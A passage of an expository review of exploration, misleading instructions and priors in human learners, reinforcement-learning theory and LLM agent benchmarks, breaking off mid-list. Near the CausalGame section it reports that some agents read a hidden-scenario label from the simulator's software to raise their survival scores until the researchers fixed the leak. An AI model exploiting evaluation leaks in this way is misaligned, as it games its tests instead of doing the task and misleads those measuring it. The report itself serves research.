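### False instructions given to people

People can hold on to false instructions even when they regularly see evidence against them. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) asked participants to choose between symbols that earned rewards with different probabilities, and falsely told them that one symbol had the highest or lowest chance of a reward. The instruction continued to influence their choices despite contrary experience.

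Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues used a similar task in *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (2022). In one pair of symbols, E was correct 80 per cent of the time and F only 30 per cent. The researchers told participants that F had the best chance of all the symbols, and participants had to pass a test of whether they understood this. To measure the instruction's effect, the researchers included another pair with the same odds but no false instruction. The false instruction influenced 120 healthy people and 102 patients about equally, but the healthy people overcame it faster.

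According to *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018), feedback only partly corrects biases of this kind. In the paper's own experiment, each pair of symbols appeared 80 times during training. That is too few to tell whether the bias is permanent or just slow to correct, but mathematical models of how people learn can show what would happen with more experience.

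The model that best fitted the data of Doll and colleagues was one of confirmation bias, in which people learn more from outcomes that agree with the instruction and less from those that don't. Suppose a learner keeps an estimate Q of how often a symbol is correct. After a success, the estimate rises by a(1 − Q), and after a failure, it falls by bQ, where a and b are the learning rates for successes and failures. If the true chance of success is p, the estimate settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

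p × a(1 − Q) = (1 − p) × bQ

Q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

An unbiased learner has a = b, so Q settles at p, which is 0.3 for symbol F. If the false instruction triples a and cuts b to a third, Q settles at about 0.79 instead, so F looks almost as good as E, which is correct 80 per cent of the time. More experience will not correct this, because the bias distorts every new outcome in the same way.

*Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* describes the same difference between delay and lock-in. If people's expectations only influence what they feel, their judgments should still approach the truth, though more slowly. If people also learn less from experiences that contradict their expectations, their judgments may never reach the truth, and the error can grow.

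Tardiff and colleagues found that a different model best fitted their 103 participants. In this model, people learn the true values but add a fixed bonus to the recommended symbol's value whenever they choose. If F is recommended and the learned values are 0.8 for E and 0.3 for F, they will favour F if the bonus exceeds 0.5. The GPT-4 agent failed in a similar way when it noted how many diamonds a table requires and then went to collect wood, since it had the right information but didn't act on it.

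The two models imply different remedies. In the first, the person's estimates are wrong, so they would have to stop trusting the instruction and also relearn how good the symbol is. In the second, the person already has the true values, so they could choose correctly as soon as they stopped trusting the instruction.

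## What happens when the knowledge an agent needs is missing?

An agent that lacks the knowledge it needs can often get it by exploring, and the best current models do this well in short games with fixed rules. But they tend to stop exploring once they have a strategy that partly works. An agent can also complete its tasks while learning little about its environment.

The Minecraft agents that couldn't find ore already had the rules of the game and lacked only local facts. Testing how a language model performs without the rules is harder. Any existing game may appear in the model's pretraining data, so if the model improves with practice, it may only be recalling that data. Researchers have therefore designed new games.

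### Twenty new games

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. The player receives a goal and a list of possible actions, reads what happens after each action, and gets a score at the end.

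An agent plays each game five times in a row, or ten times if the game is especially hard. Its weights stay the same, but it can use what happened in its earlier attempts. It plays three such series, starting each with no memory of the previous ones. Ten of the games are identical on every attempt. In the other ten, details such as the characters or the menu change, but the rules don't.

A score of 100 is the best possible result or, in some games, the researchers' estimate of it. The table shows each player's best score in a series and its average over all attempts. Points lost while exploring lower the average but not the best score, so in this respect the average resembles regret and the best score resembles PAC error.

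| Player | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a model use files and run commands while it plays. Li and colleagues ran all eleven of their models in OpenCode, and Opus 5.5 did best. The older Opus 5 did slightly better in Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model, than Opus 5.5 did in OpenCode.

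The first row overstates how well people play. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and Li and colleagues picked the student with the highest best score in each game, so the row combines different people. The agents' figures are averages over three series, with no such selection. The average student's best score was a little over half that of Opus 5.5.

The agents learned from their attempts. Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points between the first and last attempts of a series when it had a full record of earlier attempts, but by only 0.3 points when it kept no memory of them. Opus 5.5 improved by 23.0 points in OpenCode, about as much as the best people did.

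### Stopping too early

The best people reached higher scores than any agent, but their average scores were lower than those of the strongest agents, perhaps because the people kept trying new things. Li and colleagues compared the three best people in each unchanging game with agents based on Opus 5. Consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for the people and 0.66 for the agents, where 1 means identical actions. After a drop in score, the people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents in 52 of 238 (22%).

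The second comparison is weak evidence that people recover better from setbacks. Li and colleagues chose these people for their high best scores, which makes new personal bests more likely, and some of the agents had no memory between attempts.

The game logs show more directly how agents stop exploring. In GemForge, the player combines ingredients to make gems, then combines gems to make more valuable ones. After a failed combination, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems". It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, although 791 were possible.

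One failure is poor evidence for such a broad rule. Suppose there are 20 untried combinations, and the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them works. If the first one fails, the chance that one of the other 19 works is

(0.5 × 19/20) / (1 − 0.5 × 1/20) ≈ 0.487

The agent should therefore lower its expectations for the remaining combinations only slightly. If it adopts a rule against all of them, it treats this small change as proof and prevents the tests that could show the rule to be wrong. The rule is a false warning of the kind described in the previous section, except that the agent produced it itself because it lacked knowledge.

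Another agent made a similar mistake in the same game. It used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. The agent had tried combining jade with opal, which produced only waste. By the fifth attempt, its instructions included a rule against combining any gems of the second or third tier. Its score had been stuck at 83 since the third attempt, so the rule didn't cause the plateau, but it forbade experiments that might have ended it.

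Weaker models sometimes failed to use the evidence they had. In three of its attempts at a game about a king with hidden tastes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had accepted some of these dishes and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and saltiness.

An agent can fail for reasons other than too little exploration. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 had information on which guests could not stay in which rooms, but it gave each guest the first room that worked, which left no safe room for the last guest.

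People also stop exploring. In a game where players predict the outputs of an unknown machine, one of the two best players ran 40 tests on the first attempt, 17 on each of the next two, one on the fourth and none on the fifth. The other ran none after the second attempt. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the players were tired, frustrated or confident. Opus 5 wrote programs to find the machine's rules and check whether other rules fit the data equally well.

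### Full histories and summaries

The GemForge mistakes suggest that an agent should keep a record of what happened so that it can question its conclusions later. Li and colleagues tested this with three models. In one version, the agent's prompt contained the full text of its earlier attempts, except for the oldest ones if space ran out. In others, the agent processed its experience first, as in Reflexion, where it wrote a few short lessons after each attempt.

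Each cell shows the best score, followed by the average score:

| Model | No memory | Full history | Reflexion | EvoTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 54.7 / 31.9 | 63.3 / 48.0 | 61.6 / 40.4 | 62.4 / 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4 / 36.6 | 60.9 / 48.2 | 64.8 / 48.8 | 66.1 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.7 / 30.5 | 48.7 / 37.3 | 53.5 / 34.4 | 47.5 / 31.8 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the result for Kimi K3, where the full history did best or tied for best. But the full history's best score was only 0.9 points higher than EvoTest's, and scores typically varied by about 4 points between series. The two differed more clearly in improvement, which was 16.9 points with the full history and 1.8 with EvoTest.

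With Opus 5, both Reflexion and EvoTest beat the full history. With GPT-5 Mini, the full history gave the highest average score but not the highest best score, so full histories don't consistently beat summaries. They should help most when an early conclusion is wrong and the agent needs the original evidence to notice. Summaries may work better when the model writes good ones, and they usually use fewer tokens. With Opus 5, the full history used about seven times as many tokens per attempt as Reflexion.

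An agent can also keep a detailed record and decide when to consult it, as in OpenCode. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did better this way than with any of the methods in the table. GPT-5 Mini did much worse, with a best score of 34.0, lower than when it had no memory. Letting the agent decide when to consult its record seems to help only if the model can use that freedom well.

### A benchmark without instructions

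The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of abstract, turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come without explicit instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. They avoid language and knowledge of the outside world, and rely only on basic assumptions that people share.

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Despite their extensive knowledge, these models could not make up for the missing instructions by exploring.

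This changed within months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent in an adapted one. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model in the standard setup has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays, and it loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, condenses the earlier part so that the model can still use it.

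The adapted setup therefore supplied no knowledge about the games and only let the model keep more of its own earlier work. Keeping this work affected scores more than how long the model reasoned. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort, and at least 96.7 per cent at every effort level in the adapted setup.

The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-written program with built-in knowledge of a particular game. The model scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the program's designers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

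The best agents now also explore efficiently. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set this standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved.

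An agent can learn this way without using the largest model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model on a single graphics card. It tests its ideas about a game's rules with short series of actions, then saves the rules it confirms and the ideas it rules out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of a competition based on the same benchmark.

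GPT-6 Astra did less well in Learn2Play Bench, with a best score of 76.2, although the two scales are not comparable. One likely reason for the weaker result is that a player in ARC-AGI-3 can tell when a level is still unsolved. An agent that scores 426 in GemForge can't tell from its score that 791 is possible, so it has to decide for itself whether there is more to find.

ARC-AGI-3 also has limits as a test of exploration. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Newer models may have trained on similar games since the launch, which would make the test more familiar to them than it was to the first models.

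### Completing a task without understanding the environment

An agent may complete a task by learning only the few facts it needs. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task-to-Quiz. They built 30 text worlds with rooms, keys and locked doors or containers. An agent first completed tasks meant to take it through as much of the world as possible. It then answered questions about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock and which objects were locked or open.

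Liu and colleagues mark a quiz question as unanswerable for an agent that never encountered the information needed to answer it. An agent that never went into the kitchen, for example, isn't penalised for not knowing that there is an apple there.

The agents in this table had their full history in the prompt:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
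| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but gave the fewest correct answers, and Qwen3-32B did the reverse. This may be partly due to the scoring, because an agent that completes fewer tasks probably sees less of the world, so more of its questions are unanswerable, and unanswerable questions may be easier to get right.

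GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easiest worlds, but its quiz score there was not much higher than in the hardest worlds, where it failed many tasks. Completing every task therefore didn't mean that it had complete knowledge of the world.

All four models did worst or nearly worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 answered 36 per cent of these correctly, compared with 63 per cent of questions about location. An agent can see where a box is when it enters the room, but it has to try the lid to find out whether the box is locked.

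Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is too little exploration. This is plausible, because a task gives an agent no reason to open boxes it doesn't need. But the quiz scores can't prove it, because the quiz already allows for what the agent never saw. An agent that answers wrongly may have found a box locked and then forgotten, or it may have guessed about a box it never touched.

Their comparison of memory systems supports keeping full histories more strongly than Learn2Play Bench does. Each of the three open models completed more tasks with its full history than with any of three systems that process and retrieve memories. GLM-4.6, for example, completed 61 per cent of tasks with its full history and 39 to 51 per cent with the memory systems. Quiz scores differed less, and for two of the three models, one memory system scored slightly higher than the full history.

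An agent can also succeed while its explanation is false. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 language models to design drones that survive their missions. Each model divides protection among seven parts of the drone, such as the engine and the antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which is tested with 1,000 drones.

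The agent sees damage only on the drones that return. In one version, a working antenna sends out signals that help the enemy detect the drone, so most survivors have broken antennas. An agent that looks only at the survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes the drones easier to find. To discover this, it has to try weaker antennas and compare how many drones return.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average survival rate of 68 per cent, while the best possible designs reach 78 to 85 per cent, depending on the version. Only 5 to 7 per cent of runs earned any credit for explaining the causes correctly, and even runs that met the survival target rarely earned any. Agents tried too few designs and sometimes abandoned a good one they had found. Chen and colleagues tested models older than those that now solve ARC-AGI-3, so current models may do better.

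Some agents got the missing knowledge from the simulator's software instead of by exploring the game. They found a label there that identified the hidden scenario. Survival averaged 18.5 points higher in these runs, until the researchers fixed the leak. As with the Minecraft tools that detect hidden ore, a good result didn't show that the agent had learned anything from its experiments.

### What skipped exploration would have taught

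If someone tells an agent how to do a task, the agent skips the exploration it would have needed to learn that task. But it also misses what that exploration would have taught it about other tasks.

Suppose an agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the opposite one, and someone gives it a shortest route. The agent learns what to do on each of the route's 19 squares. If it later starts from a random square, it has a 19 per cent chance of being on the route. Otherwise, it has to explore, unless it can work out the rest of the grid from what it knows. An agent that had explored the whole grid first would have taken longer to learn the original task, but it could start anywhere.

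The same applies to the crafting recipes that Nottingham and colleagues supplied to their Minecraft agent. Much of the saving came from not learning to collect materials that a stone pickaxe doesn't require. If the next task required those materials, the agent would have to learn to collect them then. An experiment that measures only the first task would miss this later learning.

Exploration best prepares an agent for new situations when it reveals why something works. In one Learn2Play Bench game, the player meets new bosses on every attempt. Each boss rewards different behaviour, and the objects on the boss's desk hint at what that boss likes. On the tenth attempt, Opus 5 used the clues it had learned earlier, usually chose well right away and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 scored 67 because it tested each new boss from scratch, which used up many of its 30 actions.

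What one boss likes is a local fact, but the link between desks and preferences is a general one. Sonnet 5 had also explored, but it hadn't turned its experience into a general fact it could reuse.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues compared games that change between attempts with versions that stay the same. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same but by only 2.2 when it changed. For Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster in the changing games.

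In CausalGame, Chen and colleagues graded each agent's report for causal reasoning, experimental design, reflection and use of data. Only the causal reasoning grade predicted how well success during exploration carried over to the final test.

Instruction can also reduce exploration by what it leaves out. Suppose an agent has a machine whose manual describes one function, and it initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine has a second one. If manuals mention a second function 90 per cent of the time when there is one, the manual's silence lowers the chance to

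(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If finding the second function earns 5 points and searching carries a 1-point penalty, the search now has an expected return of only 0.45 points. This is less than the penalty, so the agent is right not to search. Without a manual, the expected return would have been 2.5 points, and the agent would have searched.

The agent makes a mistake only if it overestimates how complete the manual is. If manuals mention an existing second function just 30 per cent of the time, there is still about a 41 per cent chance that one exists when the manual doesn't mention it. Searching for it is then worth about 2 points, which an agent that treats the manual as complete misses even though everything in the manual is true.

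## How much exploration should an agent keep in case its knowledge is wrong?

An agent should explore enough to catch the errors that would lose it more reward than the exploration does. The right amount depends on how likely such errors are and how long the agent will go on acting. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, worked out this trade-off for an agent that starts with a prediction of what each action is worth.

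### Overrated and underrated actions

The simplest version has one state, as in the choice between caves. The agent chooses T times among A actions. Action a gives an average reward of Q*(a), between 0 and 1, and the agent receives a prediction Q̃(a) of this average in advance. The predictions might come from a simulator or an earlier medical trial, and the agent doesn't know which are wrong.

A prediction that is too high tends to get corrected, because it leads the agent to try the action and observe the result. After N tries of an action, the agent knows its true average reward to within about 1/√N, and the algorithm moves any prediction outside this range to the nearest edge.

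A prediction that underestimates the best action works like a false warning. The agent may settle on the second-best action and never discover the mistake, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

Golowich and Moitra therefore require only that the predictions don't underrate the best action, a*:

Q̃(a*) ≥ Q*(a*)

They call predictions that meet this condition a distillation. A distillation may still mislead the agent about the actions in G, the set of all actions other than a* whose prediction is at least Q*(a*). Predicting 1 for every action always satisfies the condition, but it puts all the other actions in G and so does not reduce exploration.

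The number of errors in the predictions matters less than which actions they concern. Suppose 99 of 100 actions earn slightly less than the best one. If the predictions give all 100 this lower value, they are wrong only about the best action, but they don't show which action that is, so no algorithm can benefit from them. If the only error is about one of the other 99, regret can be about a hundred times lower.

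### What a reserve of exploration costs

The predictions may underrate the best action, so the algorithm ignores them for the first λT rounds, where λ is between 0 and 1. In these rounds it uses a standard method that favours actions it has rarely tried. After that, it always chooses the action with the highest corrected prediction.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Golowich and Moitra prove two upper bounds on regret:

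- If the predictions are a distillation: √(|G|T) + √(λAT)
- For any predictions at all: √(AT/λ)

The term √(λAT) is the usual regret for A actions over the λT rounds of exploration. The term √(|G|T) arises because, after exploration, the agent can lose much reward only on the misleading actions.

The second bound comes from the limited precision of the exploration phase. With 100 actions, a million rounds and λ = 0.01, the agent explores for 10,000 rounds, or about 100 per action, which measures each action's average reward to within about 0.1. It may therefore settle on an action whose average is 0.1 below the best and lose about 100,000 in total reward over the remaining 990,000 rounds.

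The table shows how the bounds change with λ if no action is misleading:

| Share of exploration, λ | Rounds of exploration | Regret bound, good predictions | Regret bound, any predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions used | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 320 | 320,000 |

At λ = 0.01, good predictions lower the bound tenfold and bad ones raise it tenfold.

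These are upper limits, and bad predictions often lose less reward. If the best action were better than the rest by 0.5 per round, the exploration phase would make this obvious. If it were better by only 0.001, missing it for a million rounds would reduce total reward by just 1,000. The loss is greatest when the difference is slightly too small for the exploration phase to detect.

Small underestimates also do limited harm. If a prediction underrates the best action by ε, the first bound rises by about εT, so an error of 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the bound over a million rounds. In contrast, *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that the worst-case performance of some algorithms that use predictions can collapse after an arbitrarily small error.

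Underestimating the best action's reward may do no harm if that action still ranks first. In an experiment in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026), the best action earned 0.6 and the next best 0.5. The agent had 500 observations of each action from a related task and an assumed limit on how much the two tasks could differ. When the data and the limit together implied that the best action earned at most 0.54, the agent still did better than one without the earlier data. When they implied at most 0.45, it chose the second-best action in almost every round and its regret grew linearly.

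### Choosing the share

The bounds suggest a simple rule for λ. Let p be the probability that the predictions are good, meaning that they are a distillation with no misleading actions. The expected bound is then

p√(λAT) + (1 − p)√(AT/λ)

For p above one half, this is smallest at

λ = (1 − p)/p

The fraction of time the agent spends exploring should therefore equal the odds against the predictions being good. If they are 99 per cent likely to be good, the agent should explore about 1 per cent of the time, and the expected bound in the example is about 2,000. At 90 per cent, it should explore 11 per cent of the time, and the expected bound is 6,000. At 50 per cent, it should ignore the predictions. The rule assumes every bad prediction is as bad as possible, so it leads to too much exploration when errors are likely to be mild.

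Minimising the average is also a poor aim if one very bad outcome would be unacceptable. The designer can then decide the largest regret they would accept and choose λ to match.

A better algorithm can't generally avoid this trade-off. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) considered an agent that favours one action, like a company that wants to lose little if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. If the agent's worst-case regret relative to that action is B, then its worst-case regret relative to some other action must be at least on the order of AT/B, where A is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With 100 actions, a million rounds and a B of 1,000, that is about 100,000, which matches the table.

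A wrong favourite adds this much regret because the agent has to explore. Suppose the agent could see after each round what every action would have earned, as an investor can with share prices. Lattimore cites an earlier result that regret is then at most about √(T ln(1/w)), where w is the initial weight on the best action. An agent that put half its weight on a favourite and split the rest equally among the other actions would have a bound of about 830 if the favourite were best and 2,300 if any other action were. Equal weights would give a bound of about 2,100 whichever action were best, so a wrong favourite would raise the bound only slightly.

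### Many states

In a task with many states, the agent needs a prediction for every action in every state, at each of the H steps of an episode. The condition must hold in every state, meaning that at least one nearly optimal action there is not underrated by much. Otherwise, underrating a single action where paths split could keep the agent from exploring the states that action leads to.

Errors also spread between states, because the agent estimates an action's value partly from the value of the state it leads to. The agent can't do all its exploring at the start, because it may not reach some states until later.

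Golowich and Moitra therefore give each state its own exploration phase. The agent keeps an upper and a lower limit on the value of each action in each state. While the limits in a state are far apart, the agent tries the action it is least certain about. Once they are close enough, it follows the corrected predictions but skips any action the limits have ruled out. A mining agent could follow its manual on the surface while still exploring underground.

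The trade-off in λ remains, but the bounds are much looser. They contain a factor of H⁵, whereas the best bounds without predictions contain only H. For episodes of ten steps, these factors are 100,000 and 10, and the guarantee with good predictions is better than the one without predictions only if λ is below about 10⁻⁸. Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce these factors. Their theorem proves that predictions can help without removing all protection against errors, but it does not show how much they would help in a realistic task.

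### Spreading belief over several possibilities

A Bayesian agent does not need a separate exploration phase. It assigns a prior probability to each way the world might be and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. In each round of Thompson sampling, a common Bayesian method, the agent draws one possible world at random according to its current probabilities and takes the action that would be best in that world. If its prior gives a world a probability of 5 per cent, it initially acts as if that world were the real one in about one round in twenty.

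Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied Thompson sampling with two actions and two possible worlds. If p is the prior probability of the true world, regret is at most on the order of √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1, and it reaches these bounds in the hardest problems. Over a million rounds, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of one world has a regret of up to about 100 if it is right and 10,000 if it is wrong. With even odds, the figure is about 1,000, so confidence again lowers or raises regret by a factor of ten, depending on whether the agent is right.

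If the prior gives the true world a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. This can easily happen when a language model writes the prior. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem and estimated how likely each was, but sometimes the list left out the true cause. Once the researchers fixed this, the agent explored far better than the methods they compared it with, even though it still had to find the true cause among many.

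When every theory the agent considers is wrong, Thompson sampling can settle permanently on one of them despite its randomness. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies what can happen with two actions. In the self-confirming case, using either action produces evidence for the theory under which that action is best, so early luck decides which theory the agent ends up with. In the self-defeating case, using either action produces evidence against the theory under which that action is best, and the agent's beliefs never settle.

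A broader prior protects against some of these errors, and in a long task it adds relatively little regret. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) analyses a problem in which rewards depend linearly on the features of an action. A broader prior increases regret at the start, while the agent narrows down the possibilities, but hardly affects it after that.

Short tasks are harder because the agent has little time to correct its prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. They compare Thompson sampling under the true distribution of visitors' tastes with the same method under a wrong one. The loss in reward over H rounds is at most

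2H²εB

where B is the range of possible average rewards and ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

One factor of H arises because the wrong prior can change the agent's choice in any of the H rounds. The probability of a change is at most 2ε in each round, so the probability of at least one change over H rounds is at most 2Hε. The other factor arises because one different choice leads to different observations and then to different later choices, which could reduce the total reward by up to HB.

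For ten recommendations with rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 reduces the total reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. For a thousand rounds, the same ε gives a bound of 2,000, which is not useful because the total possible reward is only 1,000. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the H² factor is unavoidable for the worst priors when there are many more actions than rounds, but they don't suggest that typical priors cause this much loss.

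### How much do language models explore on their own?

A language model has a prior even if nobody writes one for it, and the names of the options alone can trigger it. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) asked models to choose repeatedly among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version, the options were farm fields named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The names either matched the rewards or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

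The table shows regret as a share of the maximum possible, in runs where each field always gave the same reward:

| Agent | Random names | Correct names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With fixed rewards, trying each field once would have shown which was best. Qwen and OLMo often didn't do this, so misleading names greatly reduced their performance. Compared with random names, Qwen lost far more from misleading names (0.56) than it gained from correct ones (0.12). For OLMo, which did poorly even with random names, the loss and the gain were both 0.44. Gemini explored enough for the names to make little difference. This didn't hold in a slightly harder task, where it had to recommend clothes using information about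 customers and the climate. There, its regret was 0.07 with helpful product names and 0.56 with misleading ones.

Austin and colleagues also warned the models that names might be misleading and told them to explore. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, as a larger λ would, but the effect's size varied widely. The models explored much more after a negative reward than after a positive one, even though adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which option is best. The experiment had only ten runs per condition and used fairly small models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

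A language model can instead supply predictions while a conventional algorithm handles the exploration. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes a method in which a language model estimates what the unchosen options would have earned, and these estimates lose weight as real data accumulate. The estimates improved results in fields where the model had relevant knowledge and worsened them where it could not interpret the data.

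Other kinds of prior knowledge can make early results more dependable without changing the long-run outcome. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that learns which language model should answer each request. Starting from historical data reduced its regret by 9 to 37 per cent, although the smallest of these reductions could be due to chance. It also prevented the very poor runs that occasionally occurred without such data. These gains depend on the historical data being a roughly correct guide to which model to choose.

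### When is a test worth its cost?

Reserving a share of rounds makes sense when the agent has to learn from many small trials. If a single test can settle a question, the agent can compare costs directly. Let p be the probability that a belief is false, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c the cost of the test. A test that always detects the error is worth making if

c < pL

Suppose an agent has read in a manual that there is no lava behind a wall. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this is wrong and falling in would reduce the agent's reward by 200, it should give up at most 10 units of reward to check. If the check detects only half of such errors, it should give up at most 5.

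For a false warning, the loss is the reward the agent misses by staying away, so it depends on how much time is left. Suppose cave A yields 0.5 per visit and the manual lists cave B at 0.2, but there is a 5 per cent chance that B really yields 0.8. Suppose also that 20 visits are enough to find out. If the manual is right, these visits cost 20 × 0.3 = 6. If it is wrong, the agent gains 0.3 on each of its remaining n visits. The test pays if

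0.05 × 0.3n > 0.95 × 6

which means that n must be more than 380. An agent with 100 visits left should believe the manual, while one with 1,000 left should check it.

The knowledge gradient, a method that Simchowitz and colleagues include in their analysis, follows the same reasoning. It values an action by how good the agent's best option is likely to look after the agent sees the result, so a test that can't change what the agent does next has no value. In one of their experiments, methods that looked ahead in this way did substantially better than Thompson sampling, which only takes actions that might be the best and so never takes one purely for its information.

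Testing a belief is sometimes dangerous. In the altered survival game, lava was harmless in some worlds, but an agent could confirm this only by stepping in. If there is a 1 per cent chance that lava is harmless, and stepping in brings a gain of 10 if it is and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, the test has an expected gain of 0.1 and an expected loss of 990, so the agent should keep its belief that lava is dangerous, even though that belief may be false.

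### When a trial can do lasting harm

The regret bounds above assume that a bad trial causes a limited loss and that the agent can continue afterward. A robot that drives off a ledge can't make up the loss later. In drug dosing, every trial is a patient's treatment. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives a lower bound on the loss from a confidently wrong prior in such settings. A designer can calculate this bound before treating anyone, using the weight of the prior, the gap between doses and the certainty required.

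Safe reinforcement learning treats harm separately from reward. The agent receives a cost for each harmful event and has to keep its expected total cost per episode below a budget, d, while it is learning. It can't do this from experience alone, because its first action might be harmful. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

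In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) supply this knowledge as a cautious policy, which is safe but not very good at the task. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain that model is.

Before each exploratory action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the cautious policy to the end. If the sum is below d, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

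Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. It may take an action that it pessimistically estimates will use 5, but not one that it estimates will use 7. The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, which limits how much the agent can explore at first. As it collects data, the penalty shrinks and more actions become available.

Between episodes, the agent practises inside its learned model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without harm. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. This encourages the agent to look for routes that yield more reward without triggering the takeover. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, which helps it show that more behaviour is safe.

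Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward it had earned with the cautious policy, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had learned under slightly different physics, SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit every time.

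The algorithm also has a proof that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode. The proof depends on several assumptions about the supplied knowledge:

- The true environment is among those that the initial model considers possible.
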